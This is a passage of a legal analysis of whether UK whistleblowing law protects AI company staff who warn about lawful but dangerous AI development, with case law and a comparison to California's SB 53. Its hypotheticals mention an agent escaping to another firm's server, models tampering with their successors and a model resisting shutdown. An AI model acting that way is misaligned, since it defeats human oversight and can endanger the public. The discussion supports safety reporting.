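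The tribunal asks what the worker believed when she spoke, so someone who gave a warning in March cannot say that she relied on a report published the following December. The later report might suggest that her reasoning was sound, but it may not count for much. William tried to support her appeal with an external review of her hospital's services, written after the tribunal had decided her case. The EAT refused to admit the review because it probably would not have had an important influence on the result.

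### The pathogen test and the loss-of-control warning

The researcher in the pathogen test should easily meet this part of the definition. She wrote to her manager a week before release, which suggests that she really was worried, and her worry was based on a definite result of 30 failures in 100 trials. If biologists later found that the model's answers would not work in a laboratory, *Babula* would still protect her, provided that her belief was reasonable when she wrote.

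The company's strongest challenge would be to the phrase "useful help". An expert in AI safeguards may know little about pathogens, and under *Korashi* the company could ask how she decided the answers were useful. She would have a strong reply if a biologist had graded them or the test had used a standard set in advance. If she had judged them alone, without training in biology, a tribunal might examine her belief more closely, although the Act does not require her to be certain.

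The loss-of-control warning is less certain to meet the reasonable-belief test, but it may well do so. The researcher's 5% estimate suggests he is sincere, since someone trying to frighten the board would probably choose a higher figure. If the company's safety framework lists loss of control among the risks it tests for, he could cite it to show that other specialists take the danger seriously.

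He would still have to explain why he thinks this particular practice creates a 5% risk within five years. His message to the board gave no reasons, which is a serious problem for the separate requirement that he disclose information. The omission matters less here, because the tribunal is examining his belief and can consider what he knew but left out. He could describe at the hearing, for example, any trial runs he had seen in which models tampered with their successors. But if the figure was only a feeling, his expertise would count against him, since a specialist should be able to explain such a number.

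He doesn't have to persuade the tribunal that 5% is correct. Another researcher might say 0.1% or 30%, and both could be reasonable. But he must also believe that his information tends to show a "likely" danger. Whether a reasonable belief in a 5% chance is enough depends on what "likely" means.

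## Whether the health or safety category covers lawful but dangerous AI development

The chance of a disaster matters only if section 43B covers that kind of disaster. A researcher who fears that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but who has no broken rule to report, can best rely on the health or safety category (d), provided that it applies even when her employer is acting lawfully. The wording of the Act supports that reading, and the EAT adopted it in *Norbrook*, the case about driving in snow. None of the judgments discussed here concerns AI, so applying them to an AI developer means arguing by analogy.

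### The argument from the wording

Under category (d) of *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B* (1996), a worker's information must tend to show that something has endangered or is endangering "the health or safety of any individual", or that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". The argument that this covers lawful conduct has four steps:

1. Category (d) describes a danger to someone and does not mention a breach of any rule.
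2. Category (b) already covers breaches of legal obligations, so (d) would add almost nothing if it covered only unlawful dangers.
3. The person in danger can be "any individual", inside or outside the company.
4. So if a lawful way of building or releasing an AI model endangers someone, information about it can fall within (d).

The most secure claim is that (d) requires no legal breach. Parliament required a breach in categories (a) and (b), which concern crimes and legal obligations, but not in (d). Category (d) also covers people being "endangered", whereas (e) requires the environment to be "damaged". Someone can be endangered without being harmed, so a near miss can fall within (d).

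If (d) covered only unlawful dangers, it would be largely redundant, because the category for breaches of legal obligations already covers them. That is a reason to accept the plain meaning of (d), but it would not prove much by itself, because other categories in the list also overlap. A criminal offence is nearly always a breach of a legal obligation too, and much sexual harassment was already unlawful when Parliament gave it its own category. Parliament might likewise have listed unlawful dangers separately for emphasis. But the other overlaps follow from the words Parliament used, whereas an employer who wants to confine (d) to unlawful dangers has to add a condition that isn't there.

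### Norbrook and Beatt

*Norbrook* is the closest authority. The company's barrister argued that a worker must disclose some wrongdoing or failure, and that the sales manager's emails identified none. He relied on an earlier case, *Goode v Marks and Spencer*, in which the claimant needed to show a breach of a legal obligation.

Mrs Justice Slade, sitting in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, distinguished *Goode* because it concerned a different category. She accepted that endangering someone may also break the law, but held that because danger has a separate provision, (d) "is not restricted to breaches of a legal obligation". This is the redundancy argument. Employment tribunals have to follow EAT rulings on points of law.

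The decision in *Norbrook* has two limits. It was a preliminary ruling that the emails were capable of qualifying, so the claim still had to go to a full hearing. The manager, who represented himself, also alleged that the company had breached the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and several duties in regulations made in 1999, including the duty to assess risks to employees. The two sides therefore did not agree that the company had acted lawfully, but the judge did not rely on any of the alleged breaches, and her reasoning would apply equally if there had been none.

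The Court of Appeal's decision in *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017) shows how the category works in a hospital. Kevin Beatt was a consultant cardiologist in a unit that treated heart conditions with catheters. On 9 June 2011 managers suspended the unit's head nurse while Beatt was performing a procedure. Complications had developed, and the patient died. Beatt believed the nurse could have found a snare, a piece of equipment, more quickly than anyone else. The next day he told senior managers that the suspension had been reckless and had contributed to the death. Over the following weeks he also warned them that the unit had too few specialist nurses to be safe.

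An internal investigation concluded that Beatt's allegations were "entirely without merit", and the trust dismissed him. The employment tribunal found that eight of his disclosures were protected and that he had lost his job because of them. The EAT overturned the tribunal's decision, but the Court of Appeal allowed Beatt's appeal.

Beatt reported a staffing shortage and a management decision to suspend a colleague, which he thought put patients at risk. Employers are generally free to suspend staff, and Lord Justice Underhill identified category (d), danger to health or safety, as the one in issue, without mentioning category (b), breach of a legal obligation. Beatt's complaint is much like an AI researcher's complaint that her employer has made a lawful but dangerous decision about a release.

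*Beatt* is only an illustration. The Court of Appeal had no reason to consider whether (d) requires illegality, because the trust did not dispute there that the disclosures qualified. A hospital also owes its patients a duty of care, so Beatt might have been able to present the same facts as a breach of that duty.

### Whether a "failure" needs someone at fault

The Act calls everything on the list a "relevant failure", and an employer could argue that there is no failure unless somebody has done wrong. Some of what Parliament heard in 1998 supports that argument. Lord Borrie, who took the Bill through the Lords, referred to "specified malpractices" at second reading, according to Hansard. In the later committee debate (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 June 1998 vol 590 cc611-39*, 1998), he gave "a breach of safety regulations" as an example. Richard Shepherd, the Bill's sponsor in the Commons, wanted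 staff to be able to report "malpractice that threatens the safety of the public, the health of a patient", in a speech quoted by *PIDA 23 years on* in the barristers' magazine Counsel.

But subsection (5) of *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B* defines "relevant failure" simply as "the matter falling within" the listed paragraphs, so a danger that falls within paragraph (d) is a relevant failure whether or not anyone is to blame. Section 43C, which the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* inserted at the same time, is consistent with this reading. It allows a worker to make a disclosure to someone other than her employer if the failure relates to that person's conduct or to "any other matter" for which that person has legal responsibility. This implies that a failure need not be misconduct, since it can relate to something other than conduct.

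Official guidance also includes an example with no obvious wrongdoer. *What someone can whistleblow about*, by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, illustrates a miscarriage of justice with a worker dismissed over what turned out to be a computer error.

The speeches don't all favour the employer. In the committee debate, Lord McCarthy listed putting health and safety at risk separately from committing an offence or breaking a legal obligation. At second reading, Lord Newby used "malpractice" to cover crimes, environmental damage and "threats to the health and safety of others", which suggests that peers were using the word loosely for the whole list. Under *Pepper v Hart*, a 1992 House of Lords decision, courts rely on such speeches only if the statute is unclear and a minister or the Bill's promoter clearly dealt with the point. None of these speakers discussed a danger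 that broke no law, so their remarks probably wouldn't help either side much.

### Dangers outside the workplace

The worker's remedy belongs to employment law because she stands to lose her job, which does not mean that she must be the person in danger. An AI developer might argue that employment law is concerned with risks to staff, and that the public has to look to the police or product regulators. It could quote Lord Haskel, who told the Lords on the government's behalf that the Bill was "an employment rights measure", but he was explaining the limit on compensation, not which dangers a worker could report.

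The words "any individual" support the opposite reading, as does a comparison with section 44 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which protects employees whose employer has given them the job of reducing "risks to health and safety at work". Category (d) has no equivalent of "at work". The comparison has limited force, because Parliament enacted section 44 before Part IVA and for a different purpose. But the drafters of the 1998 Act were amending the same statute and could easily have copied the phrase.

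In the second reading debate, Baroness Dean gave an example close to an unsafe AI model. Hansard records her describing a safety problem in production that leaves employees unharmed "but affects the user of the goods in question". The following March, before the Act took effect, an MP cited the loose wiring at Clapham Junction, "a risk to the travelling public", as one of the cases that showed the need for the Act (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 March 1999 vol 328 cc875-82*). He also mentioned Stephen Bolsin, who had raised concerns about the deaths of babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary. Acas now illustrates the category with an employer who forces staff to serve contaminated food, which endangers customers. If the category covered only danger to colleagues, it would exclude most of the disasters that led to the Act.

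### Unknown victims

The manager in *Norbrook* did not have to name the drivers at risk, but they were a known group, his team. No one could identify the victims of a pathogen before an attack, because they could be anyone.

It should not matter that a worker cannot identify who would be harmed, since nobody can say in advance which customer will eat contaminated food or which passengers will be on the train when a signal fails. It would also be strange for a warning to lose protection because the danger threatened many people.

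A more serious difficulty is that a danger to a whole population can be tiny for each member. Suppose a model's bad medical advice will probably kill one of its 50 million users this year, though no particular user is likely to die. The worker's better argument is that "any individual" means any one person, whoever that turns out to be, so she can rely on the danger to the group as a whole. None of the cases discussed here settles whether that reading is right, which is a separate question from how likely the danger must be.

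### Misuse by a stranger

If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that kills people, the terrorist directly causes the deaths, so the developer could argue that its lawful product has endangered nobody.

Category (d) does not specify who or what must create the danger. In *Norbrook*, snow made the roads dangerous and the company maintained that its drivers should judge for themselves whether to set out, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal still held that the emails could qualify. Section 43C of the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* also refers to failures that relate to "the conduct of a person other than his employer", so Parliament expected others to cause some of the listed failures.

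A deliberate crime is different from bad weather, and English negligence law is reluctant to hold one person liable for someone else's deliberate crime. But a whistleblowing claim makes the developer liable for punishing the person who warned about the attack, not for the attack itself, so there is much less reason to apply strict rules about causation. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests has also recognised that strangers may misuse it.

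### Risks that people already accept

A more troublesome objection is that this reading of (d) covers too much. Cars, ladders and alcohol are lawful but injure people every day. If information about any lawful danger can qualify, a car worker might claim protection for telling his manager that cars kill people.

The other parts of the definition exclude some of these cases, since a worker must disclose specific information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. But a car worker who disclosed accident statistics would meet both requirements. Tribunals may therefore decide that "endangered" means more than the ordinary risk people accept when they use a familiar product. The cases discussed here do not address this question.

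AI developers could use such a limit to argue that a model which only repeats what is in textbooks and search results has not put anyone in more danger than before. For this reason, testers often measure how much better novices do with a model than with the internet alone, a difference they call "uplift". A worker who can report uplift has a good answer to the developer's argument. Without that evidence, she may have to explain why the model's help matters when so much information is already public.

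### Which AI harms reach health or safety

Whether an AI harm falls within (d) depends on whether it is likely to injure someone or make them ill, not on the size of the harm. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself fits the category much more easily than a manipulated election, even though the election could do more damage to a country.

| AI harm | Usually within (d)? | What could change the answer |
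|---|---|---|
| Help with making a pathogen | Yes | The model adds nothing to what a novice could easily find |
| A cyberattack on a hospital | Yes | The attack reaches only systems that do not affect care |
| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | Yes | The evidence shows only that users found it upsetting |
| Loss of control over a powerful system | Probably | The warning gives no idea how people would get hurt |
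| Biased decisions | No | A diagnostic tool misses disease in one group of patients |
| Loss of privacy | No | A model reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner |
| Lost jobs | No | The worker has evidence of a direct effect on people's health |
| Election manipulation | No | The false messages incite violence |

Harms that usually fall outside the health or safety category may still qualify under another category. Biased decisions and misuse of personal data, for example, are often unlawful.

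A tribunal would probably find the link between AI job losses and health too indirect for this category, even though unemployment can damage people's health and a very literal reading would cover any plan to replace staff with AI. It would be harder to reject a warning that a hospital planned to replace its night nurses with software that could not recognise a stroke, because patients would be in immediate danger.

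A warning about loss of control can fit the health or safety category because a system that nobody could stop might kill people. But the researcher's loss-of-control warning does not mention death or injury, and a system could be impossible to stop without endangering anyone. He would be relying on the board to understand why experts fear such systems, which it probably would if the company's own safety framework described the danger. One sentence about how an uncontrolled system might injure people would fill the kind of gap that weakened the claim in *Capeling*.

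An alarming AI incident can fall outside (d). In the escaped agent example, the tester does not report a danger to anyone's health. Her case would be different if the server the agent entered had controlled hospital equipment. Otherwise, she has a better chance with the categories for crimes and breaches of legal obligations.

Some AI researchers also worry that training could harm the models themselves. Category (d) would not cover that concern, because "individual" in a British statute ordinarily means a human being.

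### Psychological harm

The borderline cases mostly involve mental health. Part IVA does not define "health", and nothing in the section limits it to physical health. In guidance written before the April 2026 amendment, Acas said that a worker could already report sexual harassment if it was a crime or "a danger to health and safety". Harassment often causes psychological harm, so the guidance is consistent with reading (d) to include mental health, although Acas did not say this explicitly and its guidance is not law.

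An employer could reply that Parliament would not have needed a separate category for sexual harassment if paragraph (d) had already covered it. A simpler explanation for the amendment is that a worker who reports harassment no longer has to show that it was criminal or that it endangered anyone's health.

If "health" includes mental health, tribunals will need to separate illness from ordinary unhappiness. Negligence law compensates people for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for grief or distress alone, and a tribunal could borrow this distinction. But the claimant could fairly argue against applying it strictly. Category (d) covers danger as well as injury, so she should not have to wait until somebody has a diagnosis.

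Suppose a worker at a company that makes companion chatbots finds that the bot often agrees with users who say they would be better off dead. This finding should fall within (d), because some of those users could kill themselves. A finding that users felt bereft when the company changed the bot's personality probably would not, unless there were signs that some had become seriously ill. Evidence that heavy users grow lonelier over time falls between these cases. Much would depend on whether the worker had reason to think the chatbot was the cause, since loneliness may instead lead people to use it more.

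### How California's wording compares

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. As Ganz and Koch summarise the definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways the statute lists.

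Category (d) is much wider than California's threshold in most respects. It covers danger to a single person, the danger does not have to be of death or serious injury, and it can arise in any way. A worker who warned that a chatbot had encouraged one user to harm himself could rely on (d), but the harm would fall far short of what California requires.

Ganz and Koch recommend that AI whistleblower laws ideally protect reports of "dangers to public health and safety", as New York's law does, and leave open how the danger might arise. British law already comes close to this. It has no AI-specific clause, but it doesn't need one to cover most health and safety warnings.

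SB 53 may still be easier to satisfy in two situations. The first is misuse by a third party, which SB 53 covers directly because its definition includes risks that a model could "materially contribute" to deaths. A British claimant has to argue that more general wording covers such misuse. The second is a remote catastrophe, because SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable" risk, which may be much less probable than the "likely" one British law requires. A researcher relying on SB 53 would still have to show that the danger was specific and substantial.

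SB 53 also counts financial damage, which (d) does not. The difference is probably smaller than it seems, because SB 53's whistleblower clause still requires a danger to public health or safety. A warning that a model might wipe out $2 billion of savings without hurting anyone would be hard to fit within either provision.

### The pathogen test and the shortened testing

The danger in the pathogen test is of a kind that (d) covers, because a pathogen can make people ill or kill them. The researcher does not have to name the victims or find a law against releasing the model, and it does not matter that a stranger would have to misuse it. The company's best reply on this element would be that novices could easily have found the same help elsewhere. Her email describes the help as "useful", which suggests otherwise, but her case would be stronger if the trials had compared the model with an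 internet search.

If the company dismissed her for sending the email, it would not be a defence that her manager sincerely believed misuse was a matter for the police and had nothing to do with health and safety. The Court of Appeal held in *Beatt* that an employer can be liable even if it did not believe the disclosures were protected.

The shortened testing is a weaker case, because the evaluator reports a broken promise and does not say that anyone is in danger. A similar omission mattered in *William*, where the consultant who treated newborn babies complained that her department had rejected feeding guidelines she had spent four months writing, "without caring about patients". The tribunal found that she was really objecting to the dismissal of her work. The department had chosen other guidelines, and she had not suggested that they were unsafe. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld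 that finding despite her reference to patients.

However, another of her complaints qualified. She reported that a colleague had finished a week on duty without handing over the patients, which she said had affected their care and left a chickenpox alert on the ward. A missed handover is a procedural failure, like a missed test, but she had explained what it meant for patients. In his warnings about the shortage of specialist nurses, Beatt also linked a missing safeguard to patient safety.

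The evaluator could argue that the head of safety needed no such explanation, because everyone at an AI developer knows that safety tests exist to find dangers, and under *Kilraine* a tribunal can take account of what both people understood. This would be a good argument if the safety framework said that the six weeks were for finding out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. But the two figures alone do not show that the model is likely to hurt anybody, because a week of testing might be enough if the company had found a faster method or if the new model barely differed from the last one.

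On the facts given, his message probably falls outside (d). It would have come much closer to qualifying if he had added that the company had dropped its tests of whether its models help with pathogens, and that its previous model had failed them. Without such details, he would have to argue that the company was legally obliged to keep its promise.

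## How likely the danger must be

A warning about deaths can fall outside the health or safety category if the danger is too unlikely. The worker's information must tend to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", and many AI warnings concern terrible harm that probably won't happen. For example, the researcher who gave the loss-of-control warning put the chance of an unstoppable system in the next five years at 5%.

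Often nobody can give a reliable figure for how likely the danger is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) finds little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to keep very capable AI under control, and quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could range "from very easy to impossible". There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, whereas a brake manufacturer can test a batch and count the failures.

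### Kraus v Penna

The main obstacle for these warnings is *Kraus v Penna*, which the EAT decided in November 2003. Paul Kraus, a human resources specialist, had a contract with the consultancy Penna to help another company, Syltone, reorganise. He said he had warned Syltone that its redundancy plans could break employment law. Personnel Today reported that he lost the contract after two days because the company doubted he could do the job. The employment tribunal struck out his claim before a full hearing, and the EAT upheld that decision.

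Kraus relied on the legal obligation category, so his information had to tend to show that Syltone was "likely to fail to comply" with the law. The EAT held that "likely" means more probable than not, so a possibility or risk of a breach was not enough, as Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures* reported. According to the passages quoted in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, Kraus failed because whether Syltone broke the law depended on what it eventually did, and at that early stage he believed only in "the possibility or the risk" of a breach.

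In *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, the Court of Appeal overruled *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another* on whether the legal obligation had to exist. According to a summary of the case, the court also said that the word "likely" does not require the whistleblower to be right, or the facts to disclose a likely offence when viewed objectively. The tribunal must therefore assess the likelihood from the worker's point of view. That comment does not set how high the likelihood must be, so the definition of "likely" in *Kraus* survived.

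None of the later appeals discussed here depended on whether a danger was more likely than not. In *William*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal recorded only that the complaint about a missed patient handover pointed to a past, present or likely danger. The tribunal had not needed to decide which of the three it was or estimate the danger's probability.

*Kraus* wasn't about danger, so a worker could argue that it applies only to the legal obligation category. The EAT did something similar in *Norbrook* when it refused to apply a ruling about legal obligations to a warning about snow. But "likely" appears throughout the list in section 43B(1), and a tribunal would want a reason to give the word two meanings in the same list. Three arguments might supply that reason or make it unnecessary.

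### Danger as exposure to risk

Suppose a company sends out a bus whose brakes have a 1 in 20 chance of failing on the journey. The passengers will probably arrive unhurt, but most people would say the company had endangered them. To endanger someone is to expose them to a risk of harm, and in category (d) the word "likely" modifies "endangered". On this reading, the exposure to risk has to be more likely than not, but the injury does not.

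The worker can accept *Kraus* and still make this argument, because a risk of injury can itself be a danger, even though a risk of breaking the law is not itself a breach.

*Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited*, a 1984 Court of Appeal decision, also helps her. Casemine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor* lists it among the authorities on which the EAT relied. The rule in *Bailey* banned employers from making anyone move a load "so heavy as to be likely to cause injury to him". Lord Justice May thought there was "clearly a risk that injury might occur" but could not call injury likely, so the employer had not broken the rule. If the rule had banned loads that were likely to endanger workers, a clear risk might have been enough.

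An AI developer would object that everything carries some risk. If exposure to any risk counts, a worker could claim protection for a warning about almost any product, and the word "likely" would exclude very little. The developer could add that Parliament used wider words in section 100(1)(c) of the same Act, which protects some employees from dismissal for reporting circumstances that are "harmful or potentially harmful to health or safety".

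The comparison with section 100 is not very strong. In *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* (2020), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, a scientist relied on both provisions after warning that a diagnostic device could give false results. The judge thought the two were unlikely to produce different outcomes on the points in dispute, but neither side had argued that they would.

The objection that any risk would count is harder to answer. The worker's best reply is that not every risk means someone is "endangered". An airline doesn't endanger its passengers by flying a well-maintained plane, even though the plane could crash. Whether a risk amounts to danger depends on how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. But the cases discussed here do not establish how great the risk must be. The Court of Appeal read "risk" broadly in a prosecution of the Science Museum, but category (d)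 does not contain that word.

### Danger that exists now

A worker who says that people are in danger today does not have to show that the danger is "likely", because the words "is being endangered" refer to the present. In *Fincham v HM Prison Service*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal discussed in *Twist DX*, a claimant had said that she was "under pressure and stress". Mr Justice Elias could not see how this could mean anything except that her health and safety was being endangered.

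This argument suits a model already on the market. A tester who finds that customers can get dangerous instructions from it is describing its present condition. The tester in the escaped agent example doesn't need to predict anything either, since the agent has already entered the other firm's server. Her difficulty is that she reports no danger to health.

An employer will object that calling a danger present still relies on a prediction. Worn brakes, for example, are dangerous today only because they may fail later. If a 5% chance of future harm isn't enough to make danger "likely", the employer would say, a worker shouldn't be able to avoid the problem by calling the same 5% a present danger. In *Fincham*, by contrast, the claimant was already suffering from stress.

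However, Parliament provided separately for present danger, and that part of the test does not mention probability. The worker must still persuade the tribunal that the risk is large enough to count as a danger, so this part helps her most when the exposure has clearly begun and the dispute is about how much could go wrong.

### "Could well happen"

A more ambitious argument is that "likely" need not mean a chance of more than 50%. In *Boyle v SCA Packaging Ltd* (2009), the House of Lords interpreted the word that way in the Disability Discrimination Act 1995.

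In a disability discrimination case, the House of Lords held that an effect is "likely" if it "could well happen". Elizabeth Boyle, a stock controller in Northern Ireland, had twice had surgery to remove nodules from her vocal cords. They had not returned since the second operation in 1992, which she credited to a strict routine of sipping water, resting her voice and avoiding noise. Then a new manager decided to remove the partition between her office and a noisier area. The law treated her as disabled if, without her routine, the condition would be "likely" to have a substantial effect on her daily life. The Lords rejected her employer's argument that this meant more likely than not.

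Baroness Hale pointed out that Parliament could have written "probable" instead of "likely". She thought that assigning probabilities to future events was often "a guessing game", whereas people regularly decide whether a risk deserves sensible precautions. She also drew on child protection law, where "likely" harm means a real possibility that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given how grave the harm would be.

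The child protection test would help an AI researcher more than the words "could well happen". It is hard to say that something with a 5% chance "could well happen", but nobody could sensibly ignore a 5% chance of mass death.

The courts have considered a similar meaning of "likely" in public health law. Mondaq's *pollution risk a likely story* describes a case in which Bristol Water prosecuted a farmer over taps that it thought could let contaminated water flow back into the supply. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest for criminal lawyers, Mr Justice Tugendhat said that "likely" could mean either "probable" or a real possibility judged by the gravity of the harm. Which meaning applied depended on the context and the problem Parliament was trying to address.

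That dependence on context is also the argument's main weakness, because the 1996 Act itself uses "likely" in a strict sense. Under section 129, a dismissed whistleblower can get interim relief if she is "likely" to win at the full hearing. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *N Hall v Paragon Finance PLC* (2024), the claimant needed "a pretty good chance" of success. The Employment Tribunal explained in *Mr Ashley South v World of Books Grove Limited* that this means a chance significantly higher than just over 50%.

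A high threshold makes sense in section 129 because an employer may have to keep paying someone before anyone has tested her case. But that threshold is a poor model for deciding who may safely report a danger. *Kraus* nevertheless relied on *Taplin v Shippam*, the source of the "pretty good chance" test under section 129.

Baroness Hale's speech also contains a point for the employer. She said that a word usually has the same meaning throughout a group of provisions. If "likely" meant a real possibility in category (d), it would presumably mean the same in the legal obligation category, but *Kraus* decided that it does not. She also said that, apart from some EAT decisions, nobody had shown the Lords a case in which "likely" meant more likely than not, though it had that meaning in *Bailey*.

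The ordinary meaning of "likely" is also a problem, because a 5% chance is unlikely by any normal use of the word. The note of *Regina v Wills*, a 1990 criminal appeal, criticises an earlier reading of a child neglect offence on the ground that "'likely' cannot include 'unlikely'".

A worker can make both arguments, but the argument that danger means exposure to risk is safer. It relies on the wording of category (d) and is compatible with *Kraus*, whereas the argument from *Boyle* requires a tribunal to depart from *Kraus*, an EAT decision on the same subsection.

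### Working through the 5% warning

The loss-of-control warning gives a 5% chance of a system nobody can stop, not a 5% chance of deaths. If half of such systems would kill people, the chance of deaths within five years would be 2.5%. The table shows how the warning and three variations on it would probably fare if the researcher has explained how people could die and has evidence for his figures.

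| Warning | Injury must be more likely than not | Exposure to danger must be more likely than not | A real possibility of grave harm is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance within five years | Fails | May pass | May pass |
| 0.01% chance within five years | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| 5% chance, from a system already running | Fails | Good prospects | May pass |
| 5% chance, but only if a new capability arrives | Fails | Depends on the chance that it arrives | Doubtful if it may never arrive |

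On the strictest reading, even a 49% chance of mass death would not meet the test. Parliament passed the statute after a series of disasters, so this result is odd and gives good reason to prefer one of the other readings.

If danger means exposure to risk, a tribunal would have to decide whether a 5% chance of mass death is a danger. It probably is, since few people would board a bus if its faulty brakes gave it a 5% chance of a fatal crash. But the researcher must also show that the exposure has begun or is likely to begin. He told the board that letting models train their successors without review was dangerous, but he did not say that the company was doing it. If the board had only discussed the idea and would probably reject it, the exposure would not be likely to begin.

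At 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, he would struggle. Even if the system would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying from it within five years would be about the same as the average British resident's chance of dying on the roads in that time. He could reply that road accidents do not kill everyone at once, and that a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing eight billion people means 800,000 deaths on average. A tribunal that considered the gravity of the harm might give that argument some weight. It would also want to know how he could tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, and showing that his belief was reasonable might then become the bigger problem.

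His position is stronger if the system is already running. If the company's current model has been training its successor without review for a month, nobody has to predict whether the company will adopt the practice. The company's not having released the model would not be a complete answer because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before it finishes training.

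When a danger depends on a capability that does not yet exist, the chance of that capability arriving also matters. Suppose the danger will arise only if models learn to redesign themselves. The researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of that within five years, and a 5% chance of disaster if it happens. The overall chance of disaster is then 1.5%, and exposure to the danger is less likely than not, so the warning fails even on the more generous reading of "endangered". If he instead thought there was an 80% chance that the capability would arrive and that the company would use it without review, exposure would be likely, although the overall chance of disaster would be only 4%.

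The pathogen test depends on a shorter chain of events. The model is due for release next week, so exposure is likely by any standard. The researcher does not need to show that an attack will probably follow, provided the tribunal accepts that giving novices useful help towards a pathogen puts people in danger.

For a possible US government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a test that would avoid most of these calculations. It would protect a worker who reasonably believed that her disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Even the 0.01% warning could meet this test, but so could many routine complaints about safety procedures.

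### What the reasonable belief test changes

A reasonable belief is enough, so the worker does not have to prove any of these probabilities. If the researcher had estimated the chance of disaster at 60% and other experts later settled on 2%, his mistake would not matter as long as 60% was a reasonable estimate when he spoke.

The words "tends to show" also help the whistleblower. The EAT said in *Bolton School v Evans*, in a passage quoted in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, that information can be "potentially powerful and material evidence" of a likely breach even if other factors eventually show that no breach is likely. The same should be true of danger. In the pathogen test, 30 failures in 100 trials tend to show a danger, even if the company has another safeguard that the researcher doesn't know about.

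But the test helps less when someone has stated a low probability. Kraus lost partly because he did not himself believe that a breach was more probable than not. If the law requires a probable injury, a researcher who writes "5%" has recorded that he does not believe injury is probable.

He could answer that he believed a 5% chance of mass death was a danger, and that under *Babula* a worker who makes a reasonable mistake about the law can still be protected. The judge in *Twist DX* accepted that tribunals should read these provisions broadly and not set traps for workers who know little law. But *Babula* concerned a mistake about whether an offence exists, and none of the cases discussed here extends it to a mistake about what the whistleblowing test requires.

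### Writing a warning that shows exposure

The most useful sentence in a disclosure says what is happening now, or on what date it will start, and how that puts people at risk. The loss-of-control warning has no such sentence. If the facts supported it, the researcher could add:

> Since Monday, our models have been training their successors without human review. Our automated checks missed all 12 harmful changes in our trials, so a model that resists being shut down could already be in use. If it attacked hospital systems, patients could die.

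He does not need to remove the 5% figure, and doing so could mislead the board. But he should say why he thinks that risk is too high, for example by writing, "I believe that a 5% chance of mass death is a serious danger to the public." That makes it harder for the company to treat the figure as his admission that there is nothing to worry about.

In the pathogen test, the researcher has already given the release date. She could add that anyone with an account will be able to get the same help from that day on.

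A worker who only hints at a danger risks losing protection. In one of the emails in *Twist DX*, the scientist referred to a "Black Swan event", and he later explained that his readers would have understood this as a catastrophic product failure. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that six of his seven disclosures, as set out in his claim, had no reasonable prospect of qualifying, but it gave him 28 days to apply to amend his case.

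Babula's claim originally included the health or safety category because the previous lecturer had wished for an attack on London. He then faced written questions about how and when anyone's health or safety had been endangered, and by whom. A worker can answer those questions in the warning itself. If the danger has not started, she should say when she expects it to start and why, because falsely claiming that it is already present would give her employer a reason to doubt the rest of the warning.

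## Breach of the law and the other categories

In the shortened testing example, the evaluator reports a broken promise but no danger, so he has little chance under the health or safety category. Category (b) suits him better because it covers a past, present or likely breach of a legal obligation, whether or not anyone is at risk. But he needs at least a reasonable belief that the law obliged the developer to keep its promise.

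### How precisely the worker must identify the law

Ms Korshunova was a sales executive at a brokerage, Eiger Securities. In May 2014 she discovered that the managing director had been using her computer to message clients under her name. She told him it was wrong to trade in her name without saying who he was, and that her clients didn't like it. The firm later gave three of her clients to other brokers, then dismissed her.

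In *Eiger Securities LLP v Miss E Korshunova* (2016), the employment tribunal found that Korshunova believed there "must be a legal obligation" to tell clients whom they were dealing with, and held that she had made a qualifying disclosure. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal, Mrs Justice Slade set that finding aside and sent the case to a new tribunal. Conduct can be "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance" without being unlawful, so a belief that it is wrong is not enough. Unless the breach is obvious, the tribunal has to identify the source of the legal obligation the worker had in mind, though not in detail. Korshunova had pointed to a guide from the financial regulator that described password sharing as poor practice, but the tribunal had not asked whether the guide created any legal obligation.

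Her example of an obvious breach was *Bolton School v Evans*, where a teacher told his school that its computer system was insecure. He cited no statute, but anyone could see that pupils' private information might leak and that the school might be legally responsible. With many AI safety concerns, the breach is less obvious. A researcher may feel sure that releasing a barely tested model is illegal but be unable to think of a law against it.

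*Twist DX*, the case about the diagnostic device, shows that *Eiger* does not require workers to do legal research before they speak. The employer's barrister argued that a worker who reported facts and called them "totally wrong" could not rely on category (b), whereas a worker who added that they were illegal might. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this. The worker does not have to mention the law in her disclosure, and the judge read *Eiger* as an instruction to tribunals about the findings they must make.

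It still helps if a worker says at the time that she believes something is illegal because, as the judge pointed out, her employer will then find it harder to deny that she believed it. She should also expect to name the legal obligation at the hearing, even if she thinks the breach was obvious.

Under *Babula*, a researcher can be protected even if she is wrong about what the law requires. But Babula had a particular crime in mind, while Korshunova had only a general sense that there must be a rule. If the two cases are read together, a researcher who wrongly thinks that EU law requires six weeks of testing has a stronger claim to protection than one who only assumes that some law must prohibit the conduct.

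### What binds AI developers in Britain

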